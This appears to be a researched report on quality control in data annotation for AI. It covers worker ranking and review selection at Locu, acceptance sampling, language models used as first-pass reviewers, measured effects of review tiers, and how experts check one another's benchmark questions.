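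Entry-level workers earned a fixed amount per task, based on its difficulty, once a reviewer had confirmed that the work was right. Reviewers earned an hourly wage, which was more than a typical entry-level worker made in an hour, and the Manager had the highest hourly wage. Haas and colleagues wanted entry-level workers to be quick and reviewers to take the time to write useful comments. Performance also determined how much people could work. The best 10% could work up to 45 hours a week, the next 25% up to 35, and the worst up to 10.

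### How Argonaut ranked workers

To decide whom to promote, Locu ranked everyone on quality and on speed. Each ranking ran from 0 for the worst worker to 1 for the best, and a weighted average combined them:

score = w × quality rank + (1 − w) × speed rank

The quality rank was based on the 75th percentile of error in a worker's recent tasks, the level that three quarters of those tasks stay at or below. For someone with 20 recent tasks, that is roughly the error in the fifth-worst one.

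Using a percentile instead of an average prevents a single disastrous menu from pulling down a good worker's quality score. But a worker who ruined four tasks out of 20 and did the other 16 perfectly would have the same score as someone who did all 20 perfectly. The Manager's recommendations also counted towards promotion, so a person could catch problems that the score didn't reflect.

### How Argonaut chose what to review

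A statistical model called the TaskGrader predicted how much of each task was wrong, based on factors such as how long the task had taken, how much of the software's text the worker had changed, the number of spelling mistakes and the worker's past errors. Every few hours, Locu's software used the predictions for several thousand recent tasks to set a cut-off that would send the right number to reviewers. A task could be reviewed once, twice or not at all.

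The model learned from past reviews. If it selected only tasks that looked bad, its new training data would include hardly any that looked good, and it could never learn which of those had errors. Locu therefore reserved part of the review budget for random checks. If reviewers could check 30% of tasks, for example, they would check the 25% that the model rated worst and another 5% chosen at random, and Locu would retrain the model only on that random 5%. An auditor could also use the random checks to see how much the model was missing.

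Haas and colleagues compared the model with random spot checks, using about 60,000 price lists that reviewers had already checked.

| Reviews per 100 tasks | Extra errors caught, compared with random checks |
|---|---|
| 20 | 118% |
| 40 | 54% |
| 60 | 35% |
| 80 | 21% |
| 100 | 16% |

In the example of 1,000 memos, 118% more would mean finding 35 mistakes instead of 16. The 118% gain applies only to the tightest budget. Adam Marcus, one of the researchers, put the gain at around 50% for a practical budget in a blog post also titled *Argonaut*. The earlier paper had reported a 23% increase in mistakes found at the budget Locu then used. Some gain remains even with 100 reviews per 100 tasks, because the software can skip tasks that look good and send bad ones to a second reviewer. At most budgets, the best results came from giving a second review to about one in seven of the reviewed tasks.

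Details of the task predicted errors better than the worker's record did. Marcus thinks this was because Locu kept people for so long. Half of them stayed for more than two and a half years, and by then most of those who remained were reliable, so the difficulty of the menu mattered more than who had worked on it. A vendor that hires hundreds of new workers for a week might well find that the worker's record is the better predictor.

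### What Argonaut counted as an error

These results count a line as an error if a reviewer changed it, so they leave out wrong prices that the reviewer overlooked and include correct lines that the reviewer rewrote. Locu had this problem when reviewers tidied up workers' notes, such as an explanation that a website had no menu. The notes never reached the customer, but the changes counted against the workers until Locu excluded them.

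The researchers therefore checked whether review made the lists better. Two of them examined a random selection of tasks in which the first reviewer had changed more than 5%. They saw the versions from before and after review in random order, without knowing which was which. Of 71 usable tasks, review had improved 51 (71.8%), made no visible difference to 13 (18.3%) and made 7 worse (9.9%). The two researchers agreed on 21 of the 23 tasks that both judged.

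This is good evidence that large corrections usually helped, although in 28% of the heavily changed tasks, the lines counted as errors caught did not produce a better menu. The evidence doesn't apply to the typical task, because reviewers changed less than 2.5% of the lines in most tasks, and the comparison excluded those tasks. Measuring the value of a whole tier requires comparing data with and without review.

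Random checks would also have counted some unnecessary changes as errors, so the comparison in the table is fairer than the raw numbers. The TaskGrader's advantage would be misleading only if it was especially good at finding work that reviewers liked to rewrite, which could happen. If reviewers habitually rearranged pizza menus, for example, the model would learn to send them more pizza menus, and the recorded number of errors caught would rise.

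Haas and colleagues looked at 39,180 tasks that had gone through two reviews, and compared the fifth that changed most in the first review with the fifth that changed most in the second. About 25% of the tasks in one group were also in the other, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Second reviewers might have been better at finding difficult errors, or first reviewers might have lost concentration. The two reviewers might also have preferred different wording, which a count of changed lines can't distinguish from a missed mistake.

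### How a client tests a batch

Argonaut's software made a separate decision about each task. A client receiving finished data can instead check a sample and use the result to accept or reject the whole batch, a method from factory inspection called acceptance sampling.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-stage review of work done for researchers at Peking University. Seventy annotators at a local vendor compared chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The vendor's quality team reviewed each batch, then the researchers checked at least 10% of it. They accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the annotators' judgments in that sample. At least two researchers had to approve a rejection.

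The researchers did not ask for full agreement because they thought it unrealistic and too expensive for the vendor. They also worried that it would push annotators towards the researchers' biases.

The rule works much less well on small batches. Suppose a batch has 100 items and the researchers would agree with 85% of them, so it ought to fail. They check ten. The batch passes if they find no disagreement or just one:

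P(pass) = 0.85¹⁰ + 10 × 0.15 × 0.85⁹ ≈ 0.54

A batch below the standard passes about 54% of the time. A sample of 100 from a much larger batch would allow ten disagreements, and work of the same quality would pass about 10% of the time.

| True agreement | Passes with a sample of 10 | Passes with a sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | 99% |
| 90% | 74% | 58% |
| 85% | 54% | 10% |
| 80% | 38% | under 1% |

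These figures assume that the batch is much larger than the sample, but for ten items out of 100 they are right to within two points. The number of items checked matters far more than the percentage. A vendor with poor work therefore has a better chance of passing if it delivers ten batches of 100 rather than one batch of 1,000, even though the client would check 100 items either way. Resubmitting also helps the vendor. If the client draws a new sample each time, a batch with 85% agreement has about a 79% chance of passing within two attempts, even if no one corrects any labels. A client can prevent both problems by setting a minimum number of items to check as well as a percentage, and by asking, before a batch is resubmitted, what has changed.

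The 90% threshold also has to suit the task. *GDPval* found that experts comparing two pieces of professional work agreed only about 71% of the time. A client who sampled 100 such comparisons from each batch and required 90% agreement would reject almost every batch of honest work.

### Language models as first reviewers

Since 2025, several vendors and AI laboratories have reported using language models to check work before a person does. Unlike the TaskGrader, a language model can compare an item's content with the guidelines.

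The earliest such check can happen before the annotator submits anything. Uber's *Requirement Adherence* describes a system at the company's data-labelling business. A language model splits the client's instructions into separate rules, and staff can add any that it missed. While the annotator works, ordinary code checks rules about format, a fast model checks for required words, and slower reasoning models check rules that need interpretation. Uber tried checking all the rules in one request, but the model missed some and reported problems that did not exist.

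Uber reports that the system reduced the audits it needed by 80%. This is the clearest case of software replacing some human checking, but the figure measures savings and gives little indication of how many errors still get through. *RE-AD* (2026), which describes a very similar design, reports that annotators accepted and fixed 82% of the errors the software flagged. Some annotators may have accepted wrong suggestions because that was quicker than arguing, and the figure leaves out errors the software never flagged.

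Toloka's *LLM QA* describes a system in which a language model checks every submission separately against each quality criterion. The model can open web pages and run programs, and must answer "pass", "fail" or "unable to verify", so it doesn't have to guess when a link is dead or the guidelines are ambiguous. Annotators get questions that point them to a possible mistake without giving the answer.

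Toloka compared the software's results with its senior reviewers' judgements on more than 300 real submissions, deliberately including many difficult ones. The reviewers agreed with 92% of the software's passes but only 76% of its fails. The software failed about 80% of the submissions that the reviewers would have failed. Toloka accepts the higher error rate among fails because it thinks passing bad work is worse than sending good work to a human reviewer.

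False alarms are a bigger problem when errors are rare. Scale has two language models solve an expert's problem separately and debate any disagreement, with a third as judge. On its hardest dataset, this caught 82% of wrong answers, compared with 23% for a single model. But it also flagged more of the correct answers, by an average of 29 percentage points across the datasets. Half the answers in the tests were wrong, whereas final reviewers in Scale's production work had been flagging about 9%.

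At that rate, 1,000 answers would include 90 wrong ones, and the debate would catch about 74 of them. If it also flagged 29% of the 910 correct answers, an expert would have to check another 264 false alarms, or between three and four for every real error caught. Scale ran these tests with models from 2025, and current ones are much stronger, so both rates have probably improved.

When Scale put the debate before its final human review, the share of items that reviewers flagged fell from 9% to 1%. Most of that fall may well be real, since the software had already removed many bad items, but reviewers may also read less carefully when they know that software has checked everything. Planting some known errors among the screened items would help separate the two explanations. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, is designed to reduce careless reviewing. Reviewers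 can see the label that a language model suggests, but they have to choose their own from the full list instead of clicking to approve.

Language models are also poor judges of work they can't do themselves, and vendors often pay for requests that current models fail on, like Mercor's "stumpers". A model that can't do Anna's taxes can't reliably tell whether an accountant has done them correctly. *LifeVal* uses models' failures to find faulty tasks. One model attempts each task, and a second examines what went wrong and decides whether the cause was the rubric, the request, the simulated computer environment or the first model's lack of ability. The task is a good test only if the cause was lack of ability. The second model proposes corrections for the rest, and human reviewers decide whether to make them.

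OpenAI left the final decision to people in *GDPval* too. Its models flagged tasks that seemed too simple, had no files attached or didn't belong to the occupation, but the company told experts to treat the comments as suggestions. *Finch* and LILT also kept human reviewers after their automated checks. For work at this level, language models have mostly added a tier of review before the human ones.

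Some projects forbid reviewers to use AI. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes an internal document for people who review other contractors' work on OpenAI's models. These reviewers may not use AI, including Grammarly and translation software, to review an item or write feedback. They must look for signs that contractors used AI, but may not use detection software, which the document describes as unreliable. Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, which told him that it removes anyone it confirms used AI to complete a task.

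The ban protects the human review that the client is paying for. If a reviewer pastes a memo into a chatbot and copies out the verdict, the project's records will show a human review that never happened, and if the chatbot makes the same mistake as the automated first check, neither tier will catch it.

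## How much a review tier improves the data

A review tier is worth its cost only if reviewers correct enough mistakes to justify their hours, and they can also introduce mistakes into correct work. Two research teams have measured the effect, with very different results. One found that the typical outline of a surgical instrument barely changed when annotation companies reviewed it. The other found that an AI model trained on reviewed descriptions of short video clips did much better than one trained on the unreviewed versions.

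### Outlines of surgical instruments

For *Quality Assured* (2024), Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues paid people to outline the instruments in video frames of keyhole bowel surgery. They collected 57,648 annotated images from 924 annotators, 708 on Mechanical Turk and 216 at four annotation companies. At the companies, 34 quality workers checked every image and corrected what they thought was wrong. Such workers often train the annotators too, so they are team leaders as much as reviewers. A software firm ran the experiment among its ordinary projects so that the companies wouldn't notice it, and saved each image before and after review.

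The team also tested three sets of guidelines. The shortest had 168 words, the next had 446 words with examples and counterexamples, and the longest had 961 words plus pictures, including some of rare cases. Different annotators worked with each set. Each company outlined the same 234 frames four times per set, producing about 936 outlined images.

The main measure was how far an annotator's outline overlapped with a reference outline:

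overlap = 2 × shared area / (annotator's area + reference area)

An outline of 100 pixels that shares 90 of them with a 100-pixel reference scores 0.9. With the short guidelines, review did not substantially improve the median score at any company. With the two longer sets of guidelines, review left the median unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two.

The median is a poor measure of review's effect here because most outlines were already good. On a related measure of how closely the edges matched, every company's median was at least 0.98 out of 1 before review, so review could hardly raise it. Review matters most for the worst images. Rädsch and colleagues also counted images with a severe error, meaning the annotator had missed an instrument or marked something that wasn't one. The table gives the share of these images before and after review.

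| Company | Short text | Longer text | Longest text, with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% → 17% | 20% → 20% | 10% → 10% |
| 2 | 22% → 28% | 19% → 13% | 14% → 11% |
| 3 | 21% → 19% | 25% → 17% | 16% → 12% |
| 4 | 18% → 17% | 12% → 12% | 9% → 9% |
| Average | 20% → 20% | 19% → 16% | 12% → 11% |

The researchers call these reductions marginal, which is fair for the average but not for every company. With the longer text, reviewers at companies 2 and 3 removed about a third of the severe errors. Reviewers at company 1 changed one image in three but removed almost no severe errors.

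Guidelines with pictures improved the data more than review did, cutting the average from 20% to 12% before any reviewer had looked at the images. Extra text without pictures hardly changed the average, and two companies did slightly worse with it. Some of these differences may come from the annotators themselves, since a different group worked with each set of guidelines.

The experiment covered only one kind of image, and it may understate what review can do. To avoid giving any company an advantage, the researchers didn't answer the companies' questions about the guidelines. In an ordinary project, a reviewer could have asked the client. The annotators also knew that someone would check their work. If that made them more careful, comparing images before and after review misses that benefit. About a fifth of the images from Mechanical Turk were spam and none from the companies were, although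 the companies charged 24.5% to 81.5% as much as Mechanical Turk cost, including reviewers. Review may explain little of the difference in spam, because companies differ from an open platform in many other ways.

### Descriptions of video clips

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CHAI, a project run mainly at Carnegie Mellon University. A language model drafts a description of a video clip. An annotator writes a critique explaining what is wrong and how to fix it, and the model rewrites the description. One draft described a diver with bent legs, and the annotator pointed out that the legs stayed straight throughout. A reviewer then checks the critique and the new description, and corrects both if necessary.

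More than 600 people applied to be annotators, mostly professionals such as film-makers and game artists. They had three attempts to score at least 90% on multiple-choice exams covering more than 150 videos. Those who passed began with simple labels, such as the type of camera movement. Paid training took between one and three months and was the project's largest cost. After labelling more than 300 videos well, annotators could move up to critiques, starting with practice on 100 descriptions that the researchers had written and checked. About 20 people reached this stage, and about eight of them became reviewers.

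To become a reviewer, an annotator had to score 80–90% for accuracy on three sets in a row and finish at least one set a day. A set was ten videos with five descriptions each. The accuracy requirement was lower than the 90% needed for a bonus, though all candidates had already passed the exams.

Annotators earned $30 per set, plus $5 if every task in it was at least 90% accurate. They lost $5, $10 or $15 if any task fell to 70%, 50% or 30%. The team recorded about 15 minutes of work per video, which makes the basic rate roughly $12 an hour. Reviewers earned $15 for a set that was already accurate and up to $35 for a very bad one, so they were paid more when they reported more mistakes. Annotators could see every correction and could appeal by email to the reviewer and a manager. The managers, who were the researchers themselves, also randomly checked reviewers' work. A reviewer whose batch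 had major problems had to redo it, and reviewers with three such batches were suspended.

Cen and colleagues then trained the same kind of AI model on critiques from before and after review.

| Measure | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Caption score | 14.8 | 18.2 |
| Reward accuracy | 73.1% | 89.8% |
| Critique score | 35.7 | 41.7 |

The caption and critique scores, out of 100, measure how many short sequences of words the model's text shares with a reference text. Reward accuracy is how often the trained model rates the corrected description above the draft. Guessing would give 50%.

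These are large gains, but the test favours the reviewed data. The team set aside about 5,000 of its 20,000 examples for testing, and reviewers had checked those too. A model trained on reviewed text therefore gets credit for copying the reviewers' phrasing as well as their facts. In a fairer test, experts from outside the project would watch the clips and count the mistakes in both models' descriptions.

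The team's records make the gain harder to interpret. According to the records, 95% of descriptions were accurate after one round of critique and revision, which would leave reviewers little to correct. But descriptions of where things are in the frame took an average of 1.4 rounds, which is too high to be consistent with the 95% figure. So it isn't clear how much of the training data the reviewers changed.

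### A medical comparison

A project at the Chinese company Alibaba ran a more tightly controlled comparison. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find mistaken steps in medical reasoning, such as a missed allergy check. Language models planted the mistakes, and 86 physicians checked and corrected the labels. The researchers trained one version on the corrected labels and another on the unchecked labels, using the same 6,870 questions and three training runs for each.

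| Measure | Without physicians | With physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 84.8 | 86.5 |
| Mistaken steps found | 70.1% | 76.7% |
| Faultless answers with a false alarm | 5.6% | 2.1% |

The improvement held in all three runs, though the version trained on the physicians' labels wrongly rejected slightly more of the correct steps in faulty answers. This comparison shares CHAI's weakness, because the same physicians also handled the test questions. It also measures the value of any human checking, not of a second tier, because in almost every case one physician annotated the example and another checked it, while the version without physicians had neither. Zheng and colleagues also accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, so the gain isn't due to the physicians alone.

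### How many mistakes remain

A simple model helps to compare these results. Suppose a share e of the items are wrong. A reviewer catches and fixes a share c of those, and spoils a share f of the items that were right. The share still wrong after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The errors left after review are the ones the reviewer missed and the ones the reviewer introduced. If 100 of 1,000 tax memos like the one for Anna are wrong, a reviewer who spoils 2% of the good ones adds 18 wrong memos.

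| Mistakes caught (c) | Missed | Introduced | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 18 | 58 (5.8%) |
| 20% | 80 | 18 | 98 (9.8%) |

The weaker reviewer reads 1,000 memos and leaves the client with two fewer mistakes, even though 20 of the corrections were right.

Further rounds of review have a limit. The error rate stops changing when reviewers introduce as many mistakes as they fix, so that ec = (1 − e)f. Solving for e gives

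e = f / (c + f)

The limit is 0.02/0.62, or 3.2%, for the reviewer who catches 60% of mistakes, and 0.02/0.22, or 9.1%, for the one who catches 20%. Each round multiplies the distance from the limit by 1 − c − f, which is 0.38 for the better reviewer and 0.78 for the weaker one.

Review makes the work worse if its error rate is already below the limit. When memos have a 5% error rate, the weaker reviewer raises it to 5.9%. A vendor with excellent annotators and mediocre reviewers can therefore be paying for review that makes its data worse.

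*DuReader* (2017), a Chinese reading-comprehension dataset, shows why the limit matters. Experts judged about 90% of the workers' answers correct and fixed the rest. Other experts then checked a 5% sample from each group of answers, and the original workers and experts had to revise any group found to be less than 95% accurate. With the better reviewer in the example, the error rate would fall from 10% to 5.8% and then 4.2%, so the data would pass after two rounds. With the weaker reviewer, the error rate would stay above 5%, and a group would pass only if its sample happened to contain a smaller share of errors than the whole group.

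In the model, c stays the same from round to round. In practice, the mistakes left after a first review are probably harder to spot, so later reviewers will catch a smaller share of them.

### Estimating what reviewers catch

As with Argonaut, the number of corrections that reviewers make doesn't show how many mistakes remain. For *AbGen* (2025), a test of how well language models plan scientific experiments, second annotators checked all 1,500 examples and revised 273 (18.2%). In the model, the share that reviewers change is ec + (1 − e)f. With that share fixed at 18.2%, about 3.5% of the examples would be wrong after review if the checkers caught 90% of mistakes and spoiled 2% of good examples. If they caught only 60% of mistakes, about 12.6% would be wrong.

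Rechecking the finished work is one way to tell the cases apart. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) rechecked 100 annotations of machine-learning papers against a language model's output and found 26 wrong, although all 100 had already passed human quality checks. Many of the mistakes were about whether a dataset's labels came from people or from a model.

Planting known mistakes gives a more direct estimate of c. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) did this at Google in *MQM Re-Annotation*, with 18 professional translators who regularly mark errors in machine translations. In some of the work, the researchers mixed false error marks with the translators' own. Translators who reviewed it deleted 82% of the false marks in Chinese–English texts and 71% in English–German ones, and left 13% and 25% unchanged, respectively.

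These figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary mistakes. The researchers marked random words as major errors and chose places where none of three earlier annotators had found a problem, so the false marks should have been easy to reject.

Reviewers also differed widely. Among the English–German translators, the median reviewer kept 13.5% of the false marks, but one kept 78.8%. That reviewer was a professional who did this work regularly, but caught at most 21% of the false marks, about the same as the weaker reviewer in the example.

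Riley and colleagues also compared review by a colleague with a second look by the original translator. Translators who reviewed their own work found many errors they had missed, adding marks equal to 30% to 41% of their original number. The researchers also measured how often separate groups of translators agreed on which of two translations was better. When both groups' work was reviewed, agreement rose from about 53% to 57% for Chinese–English and from 57% to about 65% for English–German. Self-review raised agreement by roughly two thirds as much as a colleague's review did. Agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, but these results suggest that much of the benefit of review comes from spending more time on an item, even if the same person does both passes.

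The model also gives a lower bound on the damage reviewers did at company 2 in the surgical study. With the short guidelines, the share of images with severe errors rose from 22% to 28% after review. The reviewers must therefore have introduced severe errors into at least about 8% of the images that had none (0.06/0.78), and into more if they also fixed some of the others.

### Why the two studies disagree

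The researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. Rädsch and colleagues compared labels with reference outlines and emphasised the median, which was already close to its maximum. Cen and colleagues measured what a model learned from the data and compared it with reviewed text. Nobody has used both measures on the same project, so how far they would differ is unknown.

Guidelines are the best supported of the other explanations, because the surgical study varied them. With the short guidelines, reviewers presumably knew little more than the annotators about what the client wanted, and their corrections did as much harm as good. With the longer guidelines, they removed some severe errors. CHAI's reviewers had definitions, examples and rules for about 200 features of a video, and had practised on them for months. In the model, better guidelines lower e, and probably also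 raise c and lower f.

The reviewers' skill or diligence also seems to matter. Companies 1 and 3 had the same images and the same longer text, and both started with many severe errors. Company 3's reviewers cut them from 25% to 17%, while company 1's made no difference. CHAI kept about eight reviewers from more than 600 applicants, so its c could well be higher than an ordinary company's. But neither study measured c directly, and it varied widely within the one group of professional translators.

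The type of task affects how much reviewers can find. CHAI's finished descriptions average about 405 words per video and could easily contain 40 separate claims. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, about a third of the descriptions would have at least one mistake (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.33). An outline of a pair of forceps leaves far less room for error. In the surgical study, review was more likely to improve the annotations of images in which instruments were dark, overlapping or partly hidden.

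Short answers benefit from review too. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a test on one page of an 1887 directory, with 380 fields to transcribe. Two people each corrected software transcriptions, which left 3.0% and 0.8% of the words wrong. A final reviewer compared the two versions and reduced this to 0.3%, leaving two errors. The reviewer could check every word against the printed page, which someone reviewing a tax judgement can't do. One page is too little to generalise from, but c should be higher when the right answer is in front of the reviewer.

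Feedback could explain some of the difference, although neither study isolated it. CHAI's annotators saw how reviewers had corrected them. In the surgical study, reviewers corrected images and sent them on to the client, and each company annotator did only 72 images, which left little time to learn. If feedback lowers the annotators' error rate from 10% to 7%, the better reviewer in the example leaves 4.7% of items wrong instead of 5.8%. CHAI's comparison doesn't capture this benefit, because the pre-review critiques came from people who had already been learning from corrections. Reviewers may learn too. *Working in Pairs* (2018) cites earlier experiments in which workers who checked other people's answers later did better on their own.

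There is least evidence about pay. CHAI paid both roles bonuses for accuracy, but it didn't test the bonuses separately, and it also selected and trained people far more heavily than most vendors do. In the surgical study, the more expensive companies did not have better review, but little can be inferred about reviewers' pay from what a company charges.

### Whether to spend on guidelines or on review

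Rädsch and colleagues advise clients to improve their guidelines before paying for review. The argument is strongest for large projects, because a vendor writes guidelines once but pays for review on every item.

Suppose an accountant spends 40 hours improving the guidelines for the tax memos, at Mercor's average rate of $95 an hour, and this lowers the error rate from 10% to 7%. That is a smaller proportional improvement than pictures produced in the surgical study. The alternative is to have the better reviewer spend an hour on each memo, which lowers the error rate to 5.8%.

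| Memos in the project | Guidelines, cost per mistake avoided | Review, cost per mistake removed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $6,333 | $2,262 |
| 100 | $1,267 | $2,262 |
| 1,000 | $127 | $2,262 |

With these numbers, guidelines become cheaper at about 56 memos. The 40 hours and the 3-point improvement are guesses, but changing them moves only the break-even point, not the overall pattern. A small test written by experts may never reach that point, which is another reason to review such tests in full.

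Better guidelines leave fewer mistakes for reviewers to find, which raises the cost of removing each one by review from $2,262 to about $4,060. If the clearer guidelines also help reviewers catch 80% of mistakes instead of 60%, the cost rises only to about $2,540. The surgical results are consistent with this. Review removed the largest number of severe errors with the middle set of guidelines, which gave reviewers more information than the short text but left more mistakes to correct than the set with pictures.

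A third option is to train the workers. For *Controlled Crowdsourcing for High-Quality QA-SRL Annotation* (2019), researchers trained 30 Mechanical Turk workers to write questions and answers about who did what in a sentence, then kept the best 11. Each worker did about two hours of paid practice and got detailed feedback by email, which took a trainer half an hour. The researchers then reviewed only 1% of the work. The trained workers found 2.9 pieces of information per verb for 54.2 cents, compared with 2.3 for about 51 cents under an earlier method. That is 26% more information for 6% more money, though the workers were selected as well as trained.

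Guidelines and training will not prevent every lapse. One of the people correcting the 1887 directory accidentally left a whole entry blank, including fields that the software had partly got right. A clearer rule would not have helped, but the final reviewer had a second version of the page with the entry filled in.

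## Peer review among experts

If a second accountant reads the memo for Anna and thinks a figure is wrong, the vendor has only the two accountants' opinions and no printed page to settle the matter. It may also have nobody on the project who knows more than either of them.

In peer review, someone with roughly the same standing and knowledge as the author checks the work. When a senior reviewer changes a beginner's work, the vendor can usually assume the new version is better. When the two are equals, the author is as likely to be right as the reviewer, and probably more likely in a narrow specialty.

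### Three ways to check an equal's work

A vendor can ask a peer to solve an item without seeing the answer, to check it with the answer in view, or to discuss it with the author when the two disagree. These procedures find different mistakes, as a real chemistry question shows.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) published 2,500 difficult academic questions for testing AI models. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) found that one of them, about a cluster of protein and lipid molecules, used wrong masses, so the parts couldn't add up to the whole. In the corrected version, three copies of a protein and three copies of a lipid together weigh 101,553 daltons (a dalton is about the mass of a hydrogen atom). Each protein weighs 32,350 daltons and each lipid weighs 1,501, which fits cardiolipin, a lipid in bacterial membranes.

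If the author studies cell membranes and the reviewer is a polymer chemist, the reviewer can do the arithmetic but has no reason to remember what a membrane lipid weighs.

If she tries to solve the uncorrected question without seeing the answer, she will find that the masses don't add up and report that it has no solution. She needs no specialist knowledge to find this flaw. If she gets the corrected question, she may work out that each lipid weighs 1,501 daltons but not recognise it as cardiolipin, and the vendor would learn nothing about the question from her failure.

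When she can see the answer, she can look up cardiolipin's mass and confirm in a few minutes a result she couldn't have produced herself. She can also read the author's explanation. But if the sum is slightly wrong, she may assume the author knows a reason for it, or not redo the sum at all.

In a discussion, the author can explain how he identified the lipid, and the reviewer can point to the line where the sum fails. That may reveal which mass is wrong. But they have no reason to meet unless one of them has already noticed a problem.

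| Flaw in the question | Solving again | Checking with the answer in view | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masses that can't add up | Usually reveals it | Reveals it if the reviewer redoes the sum | Can trace the wrong mass |
| Right answer, wrong explanation | Misses it | Can reveal it | Can correct it |
| Two defensible answers | Reveals it if the reviewer picks the other one | Often misses it | Can establish that both fit |
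| A mistake that author and reviewer share | Misses it | Misses it | Never starts |

Wrong explanations behind right answers are common. Among the chemistry questions that failed the first check by Zhai and colleagues, 67% had a valid answer and 70% had an invalid explanation, so at least 37% had both. A reviewer who compared only final answers would have passed these questions. The invalid explanations matter a great deal if a developer trains a model to imitate them, though they matter little in a test that grades only final answers.

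### What a second opinion is worth

A simple model illustrates what reviewers can achieve by solving questions again. Suppose authors get 80% of their answers right, reviewers from a neighbouring subfield get 70% right, and the two make mistakes independently. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer one time in ten.

| Outcome | Per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 560 |
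| Only the author right | 240 |
| Only the reviewer right | 140 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 54 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 6 |

Agreement is strong evidence here that an answer is right, since only 6 of the 566 answers on which the two agree are wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence when a question has one tempting wrong answer, because two people who are both wrong are then more likely to give the same answer. If they do so half the time, 30 of 590 agreed answers are wrong, or about 5%.

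Disagreement is much harder to interpret. The author and reviewer disagree on 434 questions, and the author is right about 240 of them. If the vendor always adopted the reviewer's answer, it would fix 140 mistakes and introduce 240. If it deleted every disputed question, it would lose 380 that at least one person had answered correctly.

### How often experts dispute each other's questions

*GPQA*, an early test of this kind published by Rein and colleagues in 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same subject answered the questions without seeing the question writer's answer. They chose that answer 65% of the time, or 74% excluding clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards, so those mistakes accounted for about a quarter of the apparent disagreement. Skilled people from outside the subject scored only 34%, although they spent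 more than half an hour on a typical question and could search the web.

Reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* mostly checked questions with the answer in front of them. The review had two rounds, with one to three reviews per question. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes, which is enough time for simple arithmetic but not for working through an unfamiliar proof.

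FutureHouse, an organisation that develops AI for scientific research, later audited 321 of the test's chemistry and biology questions. It used independent experts and an AI agent that searches scientific papers (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

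Ríos attributes the high error rate to how the organisers selected questions. They accepted a question only if leading AI models failed it, and a model that gives the right answer will "fail" a question whose official answer is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submissions have a wrong official answer, and the models solve 80% of the other 950. The filter lets through 190 sound questions and nearly all 50 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21%. If better models solve 95% of the sound questions, only about 48 of those get through, and more than half of the accepted questions are faulty.

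The same thing can happen when Mercor's contractors write "stumpers", problems that the current model must fail to solve. As the model improves, a vendor has a greater need for someone to solve each stumper again.

Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the test's answers. In biology, chemistry and health the figure was 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count as disagreement. Question writers could also rebut objections, which can keep a sound but unfamiliar answer from being rejected.

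The rule for counting dissent makes a large difference. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of sound questions, at least one of them will object to 27%, but two or more will object to only about 3%. So the gap between 18% and 25% is not surprising. The 29% from FutureHouse is harder to compare, because FutureHouse covered different questions and compared answers with published papers, which can also be wrong or out of date.

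### A second check of the whole exam

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists first judged each problem, answer and explanation, and several AI models attempted the question eight times. In-house experts then decided whether to keep the question unchanged. If it had a fault that could be fixed, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose between the proposals or combined them.

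They kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions had a sound answer but a poor explanation, so the 46% of questions revised is not the share of official answers that were false.

On the questions whose problem or answer the experts had corrected, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 8% to 47%. On the full text-only test, GPT-5.2 rose from 33% to 43%. This is good evidence that models had lost marks because of faulty questions, but the size of the gain is less certain because the experts could see the models' answers while making corrections. If they favoured those answers in doubtful cases, scores would rise whether or not the corrections were right. Experts who had never seen the models' output could settle this by re-solving a sample of the edited questions.

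### Medical and professional tests

The questions in OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) have no single answer that a reviewer could check by solving them again. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries took part, and that the test has 5,000 conversations, each with criteria written by physicians. BiopharmaTrend puts the total at 48,562 criteria, or almost ten per conversation. OpenAI also published HealthBench Consensus, a smaller set limited to criteria that several physicians had validated, so users can compare a model's score on those criteria with its score on the full test.

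GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and The Decoder reports that it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another. That makes it a reasonable substitute for one doctor, but agreement doesn't show that the grades are correct.

OpenAI chose most of the reviewers for *GDPval* from the people who had written the best tasks, so they were true peers of the task writers. The specialists had 14 years' experience on average, and graders typically spent more than an hour comparing two pieces of work. Graders agreed about 71% of the time, though Patwardhan and colleagues counted two graders as half in agreement if only one called a tie. Graders who picked "better", "worse" or "tie" at random would reach 56% on that measure, so the experts' 71% is nearer to chance than to full agreement.

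Vague instructions probably explain little of this disagreement, because experts rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. Graders could also consider style and layout, on which professionals differ. Graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a person's. As models get closer to professional standard, experts will presumably disagree more often about which piece is better, even if they are no worse at judging.

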